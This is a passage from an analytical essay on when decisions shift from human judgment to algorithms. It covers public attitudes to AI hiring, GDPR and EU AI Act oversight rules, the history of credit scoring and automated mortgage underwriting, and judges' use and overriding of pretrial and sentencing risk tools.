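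The demand for reasons looks like the easiest to meet. *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) reports a study in which 4,250 Germans read about a refugee who wanted to move near his sister, a mother seeking a daycare place, and a student applying for a master's course. Some saw only the decision. Others also read that it followed the applicable regulations, or saw the general criteria. The rest received an individual explanation of either how the criteria applied to the person or what would have had to be different for another result. These individual explanations improved the perceived fairness of automated decisions more than that of human ones, and largely closed the gap between them. But the researchers wrote the explanations themselves, and a real system's explanation of its own decision may be less clear or less accurate.

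### What job seekers would trade for a human

Participants in those experiments judged decisions about other people. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers which of two hiring systems, with randomly assigned features, they would want to evaluate them. Each person made eight such choices.

| Change to the system | Gain in the chance of being chosen, in percentage points |
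|---|---|
| Wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants, down from 30% | 28.5 |
| A human makes the final decision, with AI help | 27.2 |
| A human re-reviews rejections | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent body audits for bias | 6.8 |

Applicants valued having a human decide about as much as avoiding two-thirds of the wrongful rejections. An employer that replaced its recruiters with a much more accurate AI system could therefore end up no more attractive to applicants.

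The appeals result helps separate the demand for accuracy from the other demands. If applicants valued an appeal only for correcting mistakes, they would value it far more when the system wrongly rejects 30% of qualified people than when it rejects 10%, because there are three times as many mistakes to correct. The value they placed on it differed by no more than 3 percentage points. Applicants may value the right to challenge a decision for its own sake. They may also assume that an employer with a bad system runs bad appeals, which the experiment can't rule out.

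Applicants gave almost as much credit to a system in which AI screens people out and a human picks from the rest (25.7 points) as to one in which AI only makes suggestions (28.7 points). The screening system reverses an approve-only rule, since the AI can reject applicants but not choose them, and no human need ever see the people it rejects. An employer can therefore get most of the credit for human involvement while leaving many of the rejections to software.

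### What people say and what they accept

Survey respondents can ask for a human decision-maker without giving anything up, though a human decision usually takes time or money. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, observed people's choices when accuracy affected their pay. In Switzerland, 292 people, many of them students, predicted American pupils' maths test results. They chose an estimate from either a statistical model or another person, knowing that the two were equally accurate on average. They picked the model 66% of the time when the estimate was final, and 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust it.

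The adjustments made the predictions slightly worse. The average error was 18.0 percentiles among people who could adjust the estimates and 17.4 among those who couldn't. People changed 60% of the worst estimates and 64% of the others, and they made smaller changes to the worst ones. Yet when asked whether a human should always monitor algorithms that make important decisions, their average answer was 75 out of 100.

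That loss of accuracy is small, and these reviewers knew nothing the model didn't, whereas a doctor can learn more by examining the patient. Still, *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) found that incorrect AI support also swayed people judging simulated defendants. The Swiss participants were also using the model on someone else. A student who is happy to let software make a maths forecast might object if it decided his own university place.

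*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 289 American adults who had used AI before. Each person rated nine of 45 everyday tasks by how much of the task they would want AI to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all). Travel averaged 2.40, physical health 1.95, and mental health and emotional support 1.51. People wanted more automation if they trusted the AI, had already used it for that task, or expected it to save them money. Going from no trust to complete trust went with a rise of 1.9 points, while going from no expected saving to a great deal went with a rise of only about 0.3. Experience may make people more willing to delegate, or willing people may try AI first, and we can't tell which from a single survey. The respondents were also imagining their own assistant, which they could switch off.

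In hiring, people's behaviour can differ widely from their opinions. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 poll in which about two-thirds of Americans said they wouldn't want to apply to an employer that uses AI to help make hiring decisions. Even so, the share of American organisations using AI for personnel work rose from 26% in 2024 to 43% in 2025. Some applicants don't know about the software, and others need the job. In the 2026 experiment, 7.8% of participants doubted that AI hiring was legitimate but intended to apply anyway. Applying despite such doubts is closer to resignation than to consent, but it puts little pressure on employers to change.

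Stated preferences therefore look like a poor guide to lending and other services where people can choose a faster or cheaper provider. Most of Upstart's borrowers accepted a process with no human on the company's side, although this counts only people whose loans were approved. Stated preferences are probably a better guide to courts and public benefits. People can't choose another provider there, so they express their preferences as voters, and voters who ask for human judges aren't billed for them. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviews 251 studies of public attitudes and describes more support where AI seems to assist people and more scepticism where it seems to replace their judgment. That favours level 1 in courts and public benefits, where public opinion has the most influence.

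### How the demand becomes law

Some laws deal mainly with accuracy. New York City requires employers to get a bias audit of their hiring software and to tell applicants how to request an alternative process, but employers don't have to provide one.

Article 22 of the GDPR goes further by giving people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can have a human intervene, give their side and contest the result. A lender that qualifies under either of these two exceptions can therefore work at level 3, with human review only for those who ask.

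Unless an exception applies, a human has to take part in the decision itself. Under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, a token sign-off isn't enough. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

The SCHUFA ruling of 2023 dealt with a different way around the rule. If a lender draws strongly on a score, the score itself counts as the decision, and having an employee approve the refusal doesn't take it outside Article 22. The court gave no figure for "strongly", but a lender whose staff almost never depart from the score would find it hard to argue that they don't rely on it strongly. The lender therefore has a reason to record the cases in which they did depart from it.

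American law is patchier. Wisconsin's Supreme Court let a sentencing judge consult a risk score in *State v. Loomis* (2016), while some states require a human clinician behind an insurer's refusal to pay for treatment. Colorado's 2024 AI act, SB 24-205, provided for an appeal against an adverse decision, with human review where technically feasible, but didn't specify how thorough that review had to be. Such a right leaves level 3 legal, and a reviewer could glance at the file and confirm the result. A newer Colorado law, SB 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Whether a sign-off satisfies it will depend on whether it defines the reviewer's job as closely as California's rules do.

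The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit and the courts. Makers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, guard against relying on them too much, reverse or ignore their output, and stop them. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. For most systems, though, the Act doesn't require a person to approve each decision. A bank could comply at level 3 with trained staff who check samples and can shut the system down, provided it also meets the GDPR's conditions. A clerk who signs every case without understanding the system wouldn't be enough. The Act also gives people affected by some high-risk decisions a right to a meaningful explanation, the kind of measure that did most to close the fairness gap in Germany.

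These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that summer postponed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the 2027 date are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A vendor that launches a hiring system in November 2027 and makes no substantial changes could sell it for years without building in the required oversight. That gives vendors a reason to launch before the deadline, but the GDPR will apply to their customers from the first day of use.

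## Credit scoring: how lenders gave up individual judgment

American lenders began replacing human judgment with points long before any of these laws existed. In the early twentieth century, credit managers at banks and department stores decided who could borrow. The media historian Josh Lauer explains in Marketplace's *The history of credit score algorithms* that part of the job was guessing whether an applicant was organised, mature and responsible. Some companies awarded points, giving more to professionals than to labourers, but they chose the questions partly for what the answers seemed to reveal about moral character. According to Kiviat (2019), the first statistical study is usually credited to David Durand, a doctoral student who analysed loans from several dozen banks and finance companies in 1941.

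William Fair and Earl Isaac were the first to turn the idea into a lasting business, with Fair Isaac, the consulting firm they founded in 1956. Poon (2012), in *What Lenders See*, says they wrote to fifty large lenders, offering to calculate the odds that an applicant would repay, and got one reply. By 1958 the firm had built its first scorecards for that lender, American Investment.

To make a scorecard, Fair Isaac's analysts drove from one loan office to the next and photographed handwritten records of closed accounts. Women working at home, from a roster of about 200, then coded the photographed records for a computer. The firm compared borrowers who had repaid with borrowers who hadn't, and printed the result as a table of points. Shop and office clerks added up the points by hand, so the ideal scorecard had ten to twelve questions.

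### A card and a cut-off

Poon reproduces a sample card from a 1977 Fair Isaac newsletter. Here it is applied to two invented people.

| Question | First applicant | Points | Second applicant | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years in job | 13 | 52 | Less than 1 | 35 |
| Finance company loan | Yes | 0 | No | 22 |
| Department store accounts | One | 15 | None | 10 |
| Years at address | 8 | 42 | 2 | 30 |
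| Bank accounts | Savings | 20 | Checking and savings | 34 |
| Monthly income | $650 | 42 | $1,000 | 47 |
| Bad marks on credit record | One | −13 | None | 16 |
| Credit inquiries in six months | Two | −2 | One | 10 |
| **Total** | | **156** | | **204** |

The lender still has to choose a cut-off. Suppose a repaid loan earns $100 and a default costs $2,000. The lender breaks even when 20 borrowers repay for each one who defaults, so it looks for the score at which past borrowers repaid at odds of 20 to 1. If that score is 180, the second applicant gets a loan and the first doesn't.

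A scorecard lets an applicant's strengths make up for weaknesses, so it can approve someone a loan officer might well have rejected. *The Role of Credit Scoring in Increasing Homeownership for Underserved Populations* (Fishelson-Holstine, 2004) describes the older method as a series of hurdles, all of which an applicant had to clear. Someone with less than a year in a job could fail at the first hurdle, regardless of the rest of the application.

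The first applicant's bad mark lowers his score by 29 points, because a clean record would have earned 16 instead of −13. Without it he would have scored 185 and got the loan. A loan officer could have asked about the mark and learned that it came from a disputed hospital bill, but the scorecard has no line for that. The clerk only adds up the points and applies the cutoff of 180, which the lender set in advance for every applicant.

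### Credit cards and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act

Fishelson-Holstine, who was a vice president at Fair Isaac, says scoring typically cut losses by 20 to 30% without reducing the number of loans. Even so, few lenders adopted it until the early 1970s, when bank credit cards had become well established. By the end of that decade, 60% of the largest banks and 70% of finance companies were scoring applicants for at least one type of credit.

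Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 it added race, religion, national origin, age and some other grounds. The act applies whether a person or a formula makes the decision, but Regulation B, which implements it, gives special standing to scoring systems that are "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". The Federal Reserve (2010) told Congress that such a system may use age to predict repayment, but never race, religion, national origin or sex. According to BankersOnline's *Credit scoring systems under Reg B*, the rules treat every other system as "judgmental", even a fully automated one, and the distinction matters only for the use of age.

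That is a narrow privilege, and it probably mattered less than the way regulators enforced the law. A lender accused of prejudice could show an examiner its scorecard and cut-off, but it could not so easily show an officer's hunches. Fishelson-Holstine reports that bank examiners treat it as a warning sign when loan officers frequently override the cut-off, because overrides leave room for bias. This gave American lenders a legal reason to discourage overrides, while European lenders have had a reason to record theirs since the SCHUFA ruling.

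Early scorecards were each built for one lender and drew mostly on what applicants wrote on their forms. In 1989 Fair Isaac released a general score based on national credit bureau records, which the industry named FICO after the company. A lender could now score a stranger from another state without building its own model.

### Why copying the underwriters failed

Mortgage lenders were the last to give up individual judgment. In the early 1990s, underwriters (the employees who assess an application's risk) still judged most mortgage applications by hand. Foote, Loewenstein and Willen (2018), in *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit*, describe how several firms first tried to write the underwriters' reasoning into software. The developers of one such system found that underwriters followed no fixed steps and weighed each application by intuition. Even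 a perfect copy of their reasoning would have been limited, because mortgage defaults are so rare that few underwriters saw enough of them to learn what causes one.

Freddie Mac, one of two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, chose a statistical method. Its one-page worksheet assigned each loan "risk units", and a loan passed with a total of 15 or fewer. In one example from Foote and colleagues, a borrower whose debt payments took more than half of her income got 30 units, but her excellent credit score took off 16, so she passed with 14. In another, a borrower with low debts failed because his mediocre credit score of 640 added 17 units. Underwriters had usually refused anyone whose debt payments took more than 36% of income, but in the data this ratio predicted default only weakly.

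Freddie Mac then compared the worksheet with its own staff. It had bought about 1,000 loans that its quality inspectors thought too risky. Scoring 700 of them with the worksheet took a few hours, while human underwriters needed six months to review all 1,000. About half the loans passed under each method, but often not the same ones. Over the next three years, loans that failed the worksheet ended in foreclosure almost three times as often as those that passed. The loans that the underwriters rejected did about as well as those they accepted.

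Freddie Mac was testing its own product. It also used only loans that a lender had already approved, so the usual problem of selective labels applies. The underwriters may have been better at spotting the hopeless cases that never reached this pool. Still, six months of expert work sorted these loans no better than chance, which counts against individual judgment.

### Two systems released in the same year

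In 1995 Freddie Mac released Loan Prospector, and its rival Fannie Mae released Desktop Underwriter. Both are automated underwriting systems. A lender enters the details of an application, and the software reports whether the loan meets Freddie Mac's or Fannie Mae's standards. Loan Prospector applied new statistical rules from the start, while the early Desktop Underwriter mostly applied Fannie Mae's existing manual rules more quickly.

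Johnson and Tzur-Ilan (2025) used that difference to separate the effects of new rules and automation in *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption*. Early users of one system automated at the same time as early users of the other, so any gap that opened between the two groups should come from the rules. To measure the effect of automation itself, they compared each group with similar lenders that had adopted neither system.

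Automation saved surprisingly little time. Loans closed 3.6 days sooner at lenders using Loan Prospector and 3.0 days sooner at those using Desktop Underwriter, although refusals came 11 and 6 days sooner, respectively. The new rules also changed how much some people could borrow. Among borrowers in the same postal area and income group, the share of loans above two and a half times the borrower's income rose by about 2 percentage points at lenders using Loan Prospector, from an average of 22%, an increase of roughly 10%.

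This estimate fell from about 30% in *Financial Technology and the 1990s Housing Boom* (2024) to 17% in *Automated Underwriting and Housing Market Dynamics* (2025) as the economists revised their work. Both papers find an effect in the same direction, but its size evidently depends on how they set up the comparison, and the estimate is based on fewer than thirty lenders. The main worry is that lenders more willing to take risks might have chosen Loan Prospector. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan show that lenders mostly chose the system of whichever company they already sold their loans to, and predicting each lender's choice from those older ties gives nearly the same result.

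Looser rules don't necessarily produce worse loans. Foote and colleagues report that Freddie Mac ran later versions of Loan Prospector on the same disputed loans. The 2000 version accepted 87% of them, while the human underwriters accepted 52%. Borrowers whose loans it accepted fell seriously behind on payments at only 0.7 times the average rate, so those it turned down must have done so at about three times the average. Freddie Mac had five more years of data by then, which makes this comparison less even than the first.

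### Who gained and who didn't

The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) is the most thorough official study of how credit scoring affected different groups. Its staff matched the anonymous credit records of 301,536 people with Social Security data on race, sex and age, which lenders are generally not allowed to collect. In every group, people with higher scores defaulted less.

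Average scores, however, were much lower for Black and Hispanic people than for white and Asian people. To check whether the model was using some harmless-looking item as a stand-in for race, the staff refitted it on people of a single race. An item that worked only as a stand-in would have lost its weight. Scores barely changed, but they did change when the staff ran the same test for age, because the length of someone's credit history partly reflects their age.

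Among borrowers with the same score, Black borrowers fell behind more often than others, and recent immigrants less often. The immigrants' short American credit records looked like those of young people, so a lender with a strict cut-off would have refused some immigrants who were good risks. Differences in wealth and employment might explain part of these gaps, but the staff lacked data on them.

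The Federal Reserve concluded that scoring had probably made credit cheaper and easier to get. It found little direct evidence of this, partly because scoring had been common for so long that hardly anyone was left to compare with.

For decades, borrowers could also challenge a lender under the 1974 act if a neutral-looking rule hurt one group more than others without good reason, even if nobody had intended it. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule from the US consumer finance regulator, removes that option and was due to take effect in July 2026. The Supreme Court has allowed such claims under a separate housing law, so mortgage lenders still have to consider them. Lenders that automate car loans and credit cards now face less legal risk if a model's results differ between groups.

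### Is anyone still judging the borrower?

Foote and colleagues open with Louise Beyler, a self-employed woman from Georgia who earned $19,000 a year and wanted to buy a $105,500 house. The payments would take nearly 45% of her income. Many lenders would have refused her, but with automated underwriting she was approved in three days.

For most loans, Loan Prospector gave one of two answers. "Accept" meant that Freddie Mac would buy the loan without further analysis. "Caution" meant that a human underwriter had to look at it before the lender could sell it, so the software could approve these loans on its own but not reject them.

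Referral to a human underwriter sometimes gives a borrower a second chance, since the underwriter can consider things like why the borrower missed payments. But the underwriter often has less freedom than the software. In October 2018, Fannie Mae's guide let its Desktop Underwriter software approve borrowers whose debt payments took up to 50% of their income. The limit for a human underwriter was normally 36%, or 45% for borrowers with good credit and savings. If the software referred a borrower at 48%, no underwriter could approve the loan under Fannie Mae's standard rules, however good the borrower's explanation.

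The rules about which loan applications a person must review can also change suddenly. The Federal Housing Administration, which insures loans to riskier borrowers, used to require manual underwriting for anyone with a credit score below 620 and debts above 43% of income. In August 2016 it began letting software approve these applicants.

Lenders used Fannie Mae's or Freddie Mac's system to underwrite about two thirds of the American mortgages made in 2023, according to Johnson and Tzur-Ilan. That doesn't prove that mortgages have reached level 3, because the figure leaves out refusals and may include loans that a person judged after the software referred them. If 80 of every 100 applications became loans, lenders would have used the software for about 53 of them. If a person had to judge one in ten of those 53, the software would have settled about 48 of the 100 applications, plus any it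 refused alone.

People also still do most of the work on a mortgage, such as collecting payslips and valuing the house, which is presumably why automation saved only a few days. But they mostly no longer weigh the whole file to form a view of the borrower. Online personal loans are more automated, as Upstart's 91% suggests, while some car lenders still have people make every decision.

### The five factors at the time

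Loan outcomes took a long time to appear, but Fair Isaac avoided the wait by using closed accounts, whose outcomes were already on file. An institution with good records can start automating without waiting for new outcomes.

Measurability was excellent for approved loans, and the missing outcomes for refused ones didn't hold lenders back.

Competition grew as lending became less local. Foote and colleagues estimate that out-of-state lenders made 10 to 20% of new mortgages in 1990 and around 60% by the end of the decade. A lender in another state can't rely on an officer who knows the town. Yet use of the two systems rose most sharply in 1998, when a wave of refinancing brought in more applications than underwriters could handle. The backlog seems to have been at least as important as competition in getting lenders to use them.

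Liability did little to stop lenders from automating their decisions, because a bad loan rarely leaves an injured customer to sue. It was even less of an obstacle for mortgages, because Freddie Mac agreed to buy the loans its software accepted and so took on much of the cost of the software's mistakes. Few makers of medical software offer hospitals similar protection.

The formula had more legitimacy than individual judgment. Congress had passed the act because lenders treated women unfairly, and a scorecard that left out sex and marital status looked like a remedy. The Federal Reserve noted that some people objected to losing individual treatment, but a refused applicant could try another lender, and the act gave nobody a right to a human decision.

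### The missing decades

All this makes lending look like an obvious early candidate, but it doesn't explain why 37 years passed between the first scorecards and automated mortgages. Defaults were as measurable in 1960 as in 1995, and lenders were already competing.

Record-keeping was one reason mortgage lenders were slow to adopt credit scoring. Fair Isaac was still photographing paper files in the mid-1970s, and no general score existed until 1989. Many lenders also doubted that credit scores could predict mortgage default, and the leading economic theory held that default depended on the house's value, not the borrower's history. Several firms then spent years trying to copy how underwriters made decisions.

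Lenders adopted the systems slowly even after 1995. A Loan Prospector approval cost about $400 that year, and one lender complained that the system didn't seem to save any money. Neither Fannie Mae nor Freddie Mac accepted the other's results, so a lender that wanted to sell to both had to pay twice. In early 1997 lenders ran less than a quarter of eligible loans through either system, and by 2001 the share was just over 60%.

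None of these obstacles is among the five factors. The forecast leaves out capability because it has recently risen in most fields at about the same time, but between 1958 and 1995 usable records and workable methods reached different fields at different times. The factors therefore seem to predict which fields go first better than they predict when. A field that still records its outcomes on paper, or in systems that can't exchange data, could lag by years even if all five factors favour it.

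### When every lender uses the same rules

If 100 lenders each have a 5% chance of setting their standards too loosely in a given year, and they err independently, about five will do so. The chance that 15 or more err in the same year is roughly 1 in 7,000. If they all rely on one system with the same 5% chance of error, the average is still five lenders a year, but all 100 err together once every twenty years on average. Mass defaults then push down house prices, which causes more defaults.

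Something like this could have contributed to the crash of 2008, but economists disagree about how much. Foote and colleagues found that house prices in poorer areas, where looser rules should have brought in the most new buyers, rose no faster than elsewhere in the late 1990s. They think the boom came mainly from optimism about prices, which the new technology made easier to act on. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan reply that the new rules let people at all incomes borrow more, so prices needn't have risen faster in poorer areas. They estimate that the spread of the two systems could account for a 16% rise in national house prices between 1993 and 2005. They extrapolated from a few early adopters to the whole country over twelve years, and they advise caution about the size of the estimate.

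They also found that house prices in two counties moved together more closely once lenders in both had adopted Loan Prospector, though a typical increase in shared use raised the correlation by only about 1 percentage point. Lenders weren't independent before that, because they followed Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's written guidelines, but software spreads a change faster than a manual does. In the summer of 2017, Fannie Mae adjusted Desktop Underwriter to accept more borrowers with high debts. By the following March, Inside Mortgage Finance's *GSEs See Rapid Growth of High-DTI Loans Following Automated Underwriting Tweak* (2018) had reported a surge in such loans and objections from mortgage insurers.

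Checking each lender's model separately wouldn't reveal the danger, because a credit score can keep ranking borrowers correctly while all of them become more likely to default. For the lender with the cut-off of 180, if a recession turns odds of 20 to 1 into 10 to 1 at that score, ten good loans together earn $1,000 and the eleventh loses $2,000. The borrower with 204 points is still safer than the one with 180, so a test of the ranking would show no problem, even though every lender with the same scorecard and cut-off would be losing money on its marginal loans at the same time.

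## Risk assessment in criminal justice: why judges kept the decision

Criminal justice had a statistical tool before lending did. Ernest Burgess published his tool, which counted 21 factors, in 1928, thirteen years before David Durand's study of loans. According to *The Intuitive-Override Model*, by DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues, Burgess developed it with the Illinois parole board, so it had a likely user from the start. Lenders now judge borrowers mostly by formula, but judges still decide who is jailed before trial and who goes to prison.

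Risk assessment tools for bail decisions date from the early 1960s. Predictions also played a large part in sentencing until the mid-1970s, when American states began to base punishment on what people had done (Garrett and Monahan, *Judging Risk*, 2020). Prediction returned when prisons became too full and expensive. Virginia abolished parole in 1994 and, according to the legal journal *Judicature*, adopted risk assessment so that fewer nonviolent offenders would go to prison while violent ones stayed longer.

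At the turn of the century, twelve American jurisdictions had a pretrial risk assessment tool. By 2022, eleven entire states and 228 counties in other states had one, according to *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024).

### From a criminal record to a recommendation

Dozens of jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the foundation Arnold Ventures paid researchers to build. It uses the defendant's age and eight facts about past and present charges, but not race or gender. It gives one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no warning about violent crime.

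Suppose a man arrested for shoplifting has another charge pending, an old conviction and two missed hearings in the past year. Three of the four facts used to calculate his missed-court score count against him. The fourth, a missed hearing more than two years ago, doesn't apply. The tool weights these facts and converts the total to the scale, which might put him at 5.

A separate set of rules, the decision-making framework, turns the scores into a recommendation. Local officials in each jurisdiction write their own framework and decide how much risk to accept, so one county could recommend supervised release for a man with a score of 5, and another could recommend cash bail. The judge may follow the recommendation, change it or ignore it.

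Virginia's pretrial tool also requires an interview with the defendant, which leaves more room for judgment before the tool produces a score. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work in or around pretrial services and visited eight jurisdictions. Two officers in the same Virginia agency disagreed about whether someone needs to work 20 or 30 hours a week to count as employed. Another officer admitted to changing the answers on employment and drug use in borderline cases to see whether the recommendation changed. Anyone measuring how often judges override the tool would miss these changes, because they happen before the judge sees anything.

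### Kentucky's release rate rises and falls back

Kentucky had used some kind of risk scoring since the 1970s, but not consistently. In 2011 the legislature made scoring compulsory and made release without paying bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants, which a judge could override.

Stevenson and Doleac (2018) compared release rates before and after the reform. If judges had always followed the default, release among low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points. It rose by four, from 63% to 67%, and within a couple of years it was lower than before the reform.

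Release without bail rose more, by 13 percentage points in the first months, but The Intercept (2020) reports that more than half of that gain had disappeared by the start of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Megan Stevenson told the magazine. Many of the people spared bail would presumably have paid it and gone home anyway, which would explain why total release changed so little.

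A before-and-after comparison can't rule out the effects of other changes in Kentucky during those years. But judges' decisions also varied widely under the same law and with the same tool. Some judges released more than 70% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without bail, while others released almost none. The median judge released 37% without bail, overriding the default in about two-thirds of cases.

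### Virginia's judges and young offenders

Virginia introduced a sentencing tool statewide in 2002 to identify the 25% of nonviolent offenders with the lowest risk and recommend lighter sentences for them, such as probation instead of jail. The share of eligible offenders who received a lighter sentence fell from 34% to 33%.

The scores did influence judges. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders just on either side of the cut-off, who were nearly identical except for the recommendation. Those who barely qualified for a lighter sentence were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. To find the overall effect, the paper compared changes among eligible offenders with changes among offenders the policy didn't cover. Incarceration hadn't fallen, so judges seem to have given low-scoring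 people less prison time and high-scoring people more.

Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that this reduced crime, as it ought to have. Part of the reason is age. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gives them higher scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. Introducing the tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. If judges had fully followed the tool, it would have raised that chance by 15 points and lengthened young defendants' sentences by 53%, again relative to older defendants. In the published version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that following the tool strictly would have meant less incarceration overall but longer sentences for the young.

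This is good evidence that some overrides reflect a different aim rather than a bad prediction. Others happen because judges have too few alternatives to prison. Garrett and Monahan found that 42% of Virginia's low-risk offenders received an alternative sentence in 2016, and a strong majority of the judges they surveyed said their area lacked adequate alternatives. A few judges rejected risk assessment altogether, including one who said "I also don't go to psychics" and paid little attention to the worksheets.

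Missing outcomes are less of a problem in these two studies than in lending. In Kentucky the outcome was release, which courts always record. In Virginia most nonviolent offenders got out in time for the economists to see whether they reoffended. The economists didn't try to measure reoffending among sex offenders, most of whom were in prison throughout the study.

### Two randomised trials

In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, judges received the PSA in some bail cases but not others. The trial assigned cases for 30 months between 2017 and 2019, according to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025). Court staff numbered cases in the order they arrived, and *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the first paper on the trial by Kosuke Imai and his co-authors, treats the resulting assignment as essentially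 random. All judges saw a police affidavit, and some also heard from the defence about the defendant's job, family and time in the area.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases from the trial. "Release" here means release without cash bail.

| Judge's decision | Tool's recommendation | Judge didn't see the tool | Judge saw the tool |
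|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Release | Cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Cash bail | Release | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |

Judges who saw the recommendation agreed with it in about 75% of cases, compared with 70% for judges who didn't. Both groups set cash bail in about 25% of cases, and the judges who saw the recommendation were no more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues count a decision as wrong if the judge releases someone who then misses court or commits a crime, or sets bail for someone who would have done neither.

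Nobody knows what the people given cash bail would have done without it. Random assignment solves this problem when comparing judges with and without the tool, for the reason D'Amour gave. The tool acting alone is harder to assess because it never decided cases in the trial. The main unknown is how people would have behaved if released when judges set bail but the tool recommended release. These were 9.4% of cases, few enough to allow a useful answer. The tool alone would have made more mistakes than the judges about missed hearings and violent crime, largely by recommending bail for people who would have caused no trouble. A large language model from 2024 also did worse than the judges, but current models are far stronger.

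In a trial in four Utah counties, by contrast, judges were harsher than the tool. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases in which judges reviewed files online without a hearing. The tool recommended release without bail in about two thirds of them. In those cases, judges released 20% of defendants without bail when they couldn't see the recommendation and 28% when they could. Seeing the recommendation did change some decisions, but judges still rejected most recommendations to release without bail.

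The Utah researchers had everything the judges had seen, including the affidavits. They could therefore estimate missing outcomes by comparing defendants with similar files, assuming no hidden reason explained why some got bail and others didn't. That assumption is far more believable here than in lending, where a loan officer may have heard an evasive answer on the phone that isn't in the file.

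### The case that algorithms would do better

The best-known evidence for algorithms is a 2018 simulation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues using bail cases from New York City. According to Stevenson and Doleac, its main result was that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24% without jailing more people. Researchers can't observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, so Kleinberg's team relied partly on the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. For example, if a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, researchers know how those 90 behaved. They can let the algorithm choose ten of the 90 to jail, then compare the remaining 80 with the 80 released by a stricter judge from a similar group of 100.

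In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied what happens when judges in a large mid-Atlantic city override a risk assessment tool. They relied on differences among judges, who receive cases more or less at random. Suppose judges who release 80% of low-scoring defendants see 10% of those they release miss court or commit a crime, and judges who release 90% see 11%. Extending that trend suggests a rate of about 12% if judges released all low-scoring defendants. They repeated this at many risk-score cut-offs to estimate how often released defendants would have missed court or committed a crime if the algorithm had chosen whom to release, at each judge's release rate.

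Judges' overrides of the algorithm raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing at random. The results held for different definitions of misconduct and different kinds of defendant. The law there allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so the other aims seen in Virginia do less to justify the overrides.

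The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money, which the tool didn't cover, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The better judges were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. This looks like the evidence of good overrides that Grove and Meehl lacked, but a court can't easily use it to identify those judges in advance.

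The tool beat most judges in this city but lost to them in Dane County, likely in part because the two studies tested different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested only whether the algorithm ranked defendants well. The Dane County trial also tested the cut-off local officials had chosen, which was harsher than the judges' own. A tool can rank people well and still make poor recommendations if its cut-off is in the wrong place.

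### Blame for the wrong release

Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has a 10% chance of committing a serious crime if released. She would regret jailing a harmless person, but a crime by someone she released would hurt her 20 times as much, through headlines and lost votes. If jailing a harmless person counts as 1, her expected harm is 0.1 × 20 = 2 if she releases him and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 if she jails him, so jailing him is safer for her. If his risk were 5%, the two figures would be almost equal, but a better prediction would not change how much a crime by someone she released would hurt her.

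Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts, two of which had judges facing re-election. Judges in one court described a rule, named after the local newspaper, against making a decision today that would put them in the paper tomorrow. Judges were not held to account for jailing someone harmless in the way they were for a release that went wrong. When a risk score supported a difficult release, they cited it to protect themselves from blame. When the score didn't suit them, they said they were ruling "despite" it and explained why the case was different.

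Judges also had better reasons for keeping the decision. One dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old with 0.1 gram of crack because the score rested on an old record. She also jailed a low-scoring defendant over a gun with an extended magazine, which the tool didn't consider. Judges interviewed by DeMichele and colleagues wanted more information in domestic violence cases, especially about the victim's fear. Some praised the tool mainly for helping less experienced judges.

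Fear of blame also affects the staff who prepare the recommendation. Riley describes Virginia officers who recommended against release in rape and child abuse cases whatever the score. One wanted to leave any overruling to the judge. State guidelines limit formal overrides to 15% of recommendations, but officers can get around this limit by adding comments to the report.

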